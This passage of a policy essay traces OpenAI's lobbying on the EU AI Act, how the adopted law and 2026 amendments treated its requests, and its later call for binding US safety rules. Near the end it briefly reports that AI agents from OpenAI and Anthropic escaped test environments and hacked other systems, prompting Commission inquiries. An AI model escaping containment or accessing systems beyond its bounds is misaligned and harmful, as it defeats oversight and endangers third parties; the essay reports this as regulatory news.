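Chander thought OpenAI wanted to save money by weakening the law. Others thought it wanted strict regulation to keep out competitors. John Gruber, a technology blogger who opposed regulating AI at all, accused Altman of building a "regulatory moat". Gruber (2023) cited a leaked Google paper arguing that open-source AI would outcompete both Google and OpenAI, and inferred that Altman believed this too. Lee warned that licensing could entrench Google and OpenAI by making it harder for start-ups to build their own models, but he did not accuse Altman of bad faith.

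Gruber overstated his case when he wrote that Altman wanted "OpenAI and only OpenAI" to be exempt. Any provider that met the conditions could have used the exemption in the white paper, and OpenAI would have been among the first companies to need a licence under Altman's plan. Altman had also asked senators to spare open-source projects and start-ups. Mowshowitz had mocked this kind of suspicion in May, writing in *AI #13* that OpenAI had asked for rules on the largest models and freedom for the rest, "so of course it must be a ladder pull", meaning an attempt by a leading company to stop others from following.

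Smaller developers, however, would be exempt from licensing only until their models became good enough to compete with OpenAI's best. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, made a similar point about the company's later proposals in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'* (2026). He thought strong controls on the most advanced part of the field, with freedom below it, would suit a company that wanted to control that part.

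OpenAI clearly had a financial interest in lower compliance costs, even though Altman told the Senate that he held no equity in the company and its white paper opened by explaining that its non-profit board had to put social benefit first. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI by the time of TIME's article.

It is much harder to show that this interest explains the requests. Both a market leader seeking an advantage and someone who sincerely believed that current models were fairly harmless and future ones dangerous might well ask for light rules now and licences later. The white paper and the Commission's records fit both explanations, so evidence about motive would have to come from OpenAI's internal discussions or from how it responded when lawmakers proposed binding rules for the most powerful models.

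Later critics rely on the second kind of evidence. Nemitz sees a "deep chasm" between OpenAI's rhetoric and its lobbying. He cites Altman's London threat, without mentioning the retraction, and OpenAI's 2024 opposition to a California bill on advanced models. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes Altman as going from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against "a minor safety provision" within fifteen months. The California bill is a better test of Altman's Senate testimony than the white paper, because it dealt with the kind of model he had said needed regulation.

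In 2026 OpenAI was still calling for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" in the United States. But according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the outside evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a model's release. The agency Altman described in 2023, by contrast, could have refused or revoked a licence.

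## What the adopted law did with the requests, and OpenAI's conduct since

The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It kept general-purpose systems in the Act and extended some high-risk requirements to them, but left the Commission to work out the details. It also kept the exemption for providers that excluded all high-risk uses, along with the paragraph that OpenAI had asked it to delete. The white paper therefore had no visible effect on the Council's response to OpenAI's most important request.

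In March 2023 Benifei and Tudorache proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight, such as ChatGPT, as high-risk. According to *Byte by byte*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, centre-right MEP Axel Voss objected that the proposal "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". The report says Parliament dropped the proposal before voting on its position on 14 June.

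That position instead set separate duties for providers of foundation models in a new Article 28b. They would have to show regulators how they had dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was AI-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Foundation models would not automatically be classed as high-risk.

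In the trilogue, negotiators considered a further tier for "very capable foundation models", with regular checks by outside auditors. France, Germany and Italy then reportedly opposed any regulation of foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. According to European Sources Online, Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The adopted Act kept an upper tier but did not make outside audits compulsory.

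### The requests and the adopted text

| OpenAI's request | The adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems whose providers exclude high-risk uses, look for misuse and reduce it | General-purpose models are not high-risk by default, but their providers have separate duties (Articles 51 to 55) | Partly met |
| Keep AI-generated content off the high-risk list and rely on the transparency article | Annex III has no such entry; Article 50 requires marking and disclosure | Met |
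| Let providers make safety updates without a new conformity assessment | Articles 3(23) and 43(4) exempt planned changes, but not safety updates as such | Mostly refused |
| Narrow the hiring and education entries | Annex III covers "targeted" job advertisements, and Article 6(3) excludes some minor uses; other uses OpenAI left out remain | Partly met |
| Make it easy to add uses to Annex III and remove them | Article 7 lets the Commission do both through delegated acts | Met, with conditions |

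The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from the systems that companies build with it. *Article 25*, in the European Commission's official online text, makes a company the provider of a high-risk system if it repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use. OpenAI therefore avoided the outcome it had feared most, high-risk status for all its general-purpose systems.

Article 25 also contains the closest match to the exemption OpenAI proposed in its white paper. The original provider must normally help the new one comply, but not if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to become a high-risk one. Unlike OpenAI's proposal, this exemption does not require the provider to look for misuse or reduce it. But it covers only the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation under that paragraph, whereas OpenAI had wanted an exemption from all the duties in the Council's draft.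 The Act has no such exemption from its rules on models.

The clause fixes the incentive problem that OpenAI identified, since a provider no longer loses its exemption by discovering misuse. It also leaves part of the downstream companies' old problem in place, because they may have to manage with less help. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a July 2026 law amending the Act, specified that where the duty applies, the help must include technical documentation, known failures and access for testing. It also introduced fines for refusing to help, but kept the exemption.

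OpenAI got almost exactly what it wanted on AI-generated content. Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. People must disclose when they use AI to make deepfakes or when they publish AI-written text on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, published on 31 July 2026, described watermarks and attached records of origin for images, which the company was extending to audio. OpenAI was still "working to expand" such measures to text. The marking rule also covers text, and the Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply.

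The Omnibus also went beyond requiring disclosure of deepfakes. Since 2 December, the Act has banned systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban can cover a general-purpose image generator if such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The lawmakers explained the term, unlike OpenAI in its proposed exemption. Safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

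The adopted law did not give OpenAI what it wanted on safety updates. Its definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the first conformity assessment, which is a wider exception than the one in the 2022 draft. A company could therefore plan for regular updates to a hate-speech filter. But the law gives no special treatment to the case OpenAI cared about, an urgent fix that nobody anticipated, if the fix affects compliance.

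The rule has not yet been tested in practice. The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, said that the Commission's AI Office was still drafting guidelines on the high-risk rules in June. Systems already on the market by the new date will mostly be exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. This favours companies that rarely change their products over those that, like OpenAI, revise them often.

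### Hiring and exams

The adopted Annex III covers placing *targeted* job advertisements, rather than "advertising vacancies" in general, so the tool that helped OpenAI's customer write job descriptions is probably not high-risk. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, supports this reading. It treats software that decides which social media users see a vacancy as high-risk, but not software that flags discriminatory wording in advertisements. These examples do not bind courts, and checking an advertisement is not quite the same as writing one, but the Commission is right to distinguish working on an advertisement's text from choosing who sees it.

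On the same page, the Commission resolves the ambiguity in OpenAI's "make decisions" wording. It classifies candidate-ranking tools as high-risk even when recruiters can override them, because the ranking is "a primary input" to the recruiters' decision. Software that assigns shifts based on workers' behaviour is also high-risk, though OpenAI's version had omitted it.

For exams, OpenAI got what it sought mainly through Article 6(3), which exempts a system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work or prepares for an assessment that a person will make. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* applies this exemption to a program that checks a teacher's exam for errors and to one that suggests questions for judging whether a student is ready for a course. A program that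 writes whole exams is less clearly exempt, because the Commission exempted the exam checker partly on the ground that it doesn't change the core content.

The Article 6(3) exception does not cover systems that profile people. A provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but simplified it.

### Duties the white paper had not sought

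Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and give the companies that build on it enough information to understand its limits. Open-source providers are exempt from these two duties unless their models pose "systemic risk". Every provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. OpenAI had requested none of these four requirements. OpenAI's *EU AI Act*, a guide for customers, states that the company now publishes summaries of its training content.

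That label brings heavier duties. Providers must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect it against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the capabilities for the label if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below that figure based on their capabilities or impact.

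Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, according to OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model, or roughly one thirtieth of the systemic-risk threshold. That is still enough to make it a general-purpose model under the Commission's guidelines, which start at 10^23 according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A company releasing GPT-3 today would have to document it but would not have to manage systemic risk unless the Commission designated it as a systemic-risk model. The upper tier is meant for the most advanced models, which include OpenAI's current flagships.

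The EU set the threshold that OpenAI's proposed exemption lacked. The Act's distinction between ordinary models and the most powerful ones is also close to the one Altman drew in the Senate, though the Act does not require a licence. OpenAI had not requested the additional rules for stronger models in its white paper.

### How much was OpenAI's doing

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament had registered in 2023 by 12 October. Companies and trade associations took part in 185 of them. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had by far the most. OpenAI, a newcomer among the top lobbyists, had seven. Four of these were in March, the month of the proposal to class ChatGPT as high-risk. Google and Microsoft each had four that month, and the Chamber had seven.

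These figures come from an organisation that wants to limit corporate access, but they rest on the members' own records. They show who met the members and when, but not what changed anyone's mind, and they would omit unregistered contacts. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, told the organisation that OpenAI had demonstrated ChatGPT, assured her it was doing all it could to make AI safe, and asked for "flexibility".

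The case for OpenAI's influence is strongest on AI-generated content. OpenAI opposed the high-risk entry in a 2022 white paper and lobbied Parliament when the idea returned six months later. Parliament dropped it within three months. But the idea's return suggests that the white paper alone had not persuaded the lead negotiators. Voss and others also had their own objections, and other companies were lobbying at the same time.

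The case that OpenAI influenced the other changes is weaker. The Czech presidency had proposed a way to remove uses from Annex III before OpenAI endorsed it. Article 6(3) grew out of a general filter for minor uses that national governments were already discussing in 2022, whereas OpenAI had asked for narrower wording in two entries. Uber and Spotify complained to the Commission about the high-risk categories, and Microsoft supported letting companies judge whether their own systems posed a significant risk. The negotiators kept the filter even though Parliament's legal service warned that the trilogue version left providers "wide room" to decide for themselves, and more than a hundred civil society organisations opposed it.

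The larger companies also lobbied harder over the rules for models, judging by the documents the campaign group obtained from the Swedish government. Meta sent member states a 134-page table of proposed rewording. Google asked negotiators to reject the tier for the most advanced models, while Microsoft wanted duties for those models only. Microsoft's paper was dated 13 October 2023, four days before the tiered plan became public, so the company apparently knew what the negotiators were discussing. The U.S. government had circulated suggested edits that August, including one that would require outside experts to be only "sufficiently" independent.

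France had the most direct power, because it had a vote in the Council and a domestic company, Mistral AI, to protect. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to Mistral, argued that Parliament's rules would effectively prohibit European language models. The coalition still did not get everything it wanted, because the Act put binding duties on general-purpose models.

None of the adopted provisions that address OpenAI's requests copies the replacement wording it proposed. OpenAI was one of several companies seeking similar changes, and it probably had the most influence when Parliament was deciding what to do about ChatGPT. Chander's 2023 verdict describes the Parliament text she was discussing more accurately than it describes the final Act.

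### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of model providers in general terms, and the Code of Practice on general-purpose AI fills in the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show the Commission in some other way that it meets its duties. OpenAI agreed to sign in July 2025, while Meta refused.

OpenAI says it "contributed to and endorsed" the code and a second one on marking AI-generated content. It does not say in its July 2026 statement which changes it sought during the drafting, so the statement does not show whether OpenAI made the code stricter or weaker. In the same statement, OpenAI asks for "pragmatic, proportionate and risk-based" rules, which is close to the industry's language in 2022.

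By signing the code, OpenAI showed that it would accept detailed obligations for its most advanced models. Signing is weaker evidence that the company wanted them, because the law had already made the underlying duties compulsory and the code offered a more predictable way to meet them. OpenAI still had a choice, since Meta faced the same law and did not sign.

### A call for binding American rules

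On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked the US Congress to pass mandatory AI safety rules before it adjourned. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the requested rules included common testing protocols, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting. OpenAI also wanted companies to evaluate their models' alignment before deployment, monitor the models for misaligned behaviour, and give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls.

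The company backed four California bills at the same time, on subjects including independent evaluation and standards for auditors. It called this "reverse federalism", meaning that states would create a national baseline that Congress could later adopt. It had already pushed to toughen a California AI safety law that it had originally opposed.

Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) fairly describes the change as a U-turn from OpenAI's earlier opposition in California, but the change is closer to a partial return to the position Altman took in his Senate testimony.

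The proposal also overlaps with European law, which already required incident reporting, cybersecurity and model evaluation. American versions of these duties would therefore add less to OpenAI's compliance costs than to those of a company that did not sell in the EU. Stanciuc described the plan as close to the architecture that Brussels had "just agreed to thin out". The Omnibus did delay the high-risk rules, but it left the main duties for general-purpose models intact. OpenAI was asking Congress for something like the AI Act's rules for the strongest models, not the rules it had resisted in 2022.

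### Enforcement reaches OpenAI

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT.

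OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic soon gave the Commission a reason to use these powers when both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both as early as that month.

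An investigation would not establish that OpenAI had broken the law. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, the gap Davidad pointed out in 2023. OpenAI's American proposal would require written notice when a model circumvents security controls, so the company has accepted in principle that regulators should be told about such incidents. If it relies on the research exemption in Brussels, it will be arguing that European law does not cover some of the behaviour it has asked Congress to regulate.
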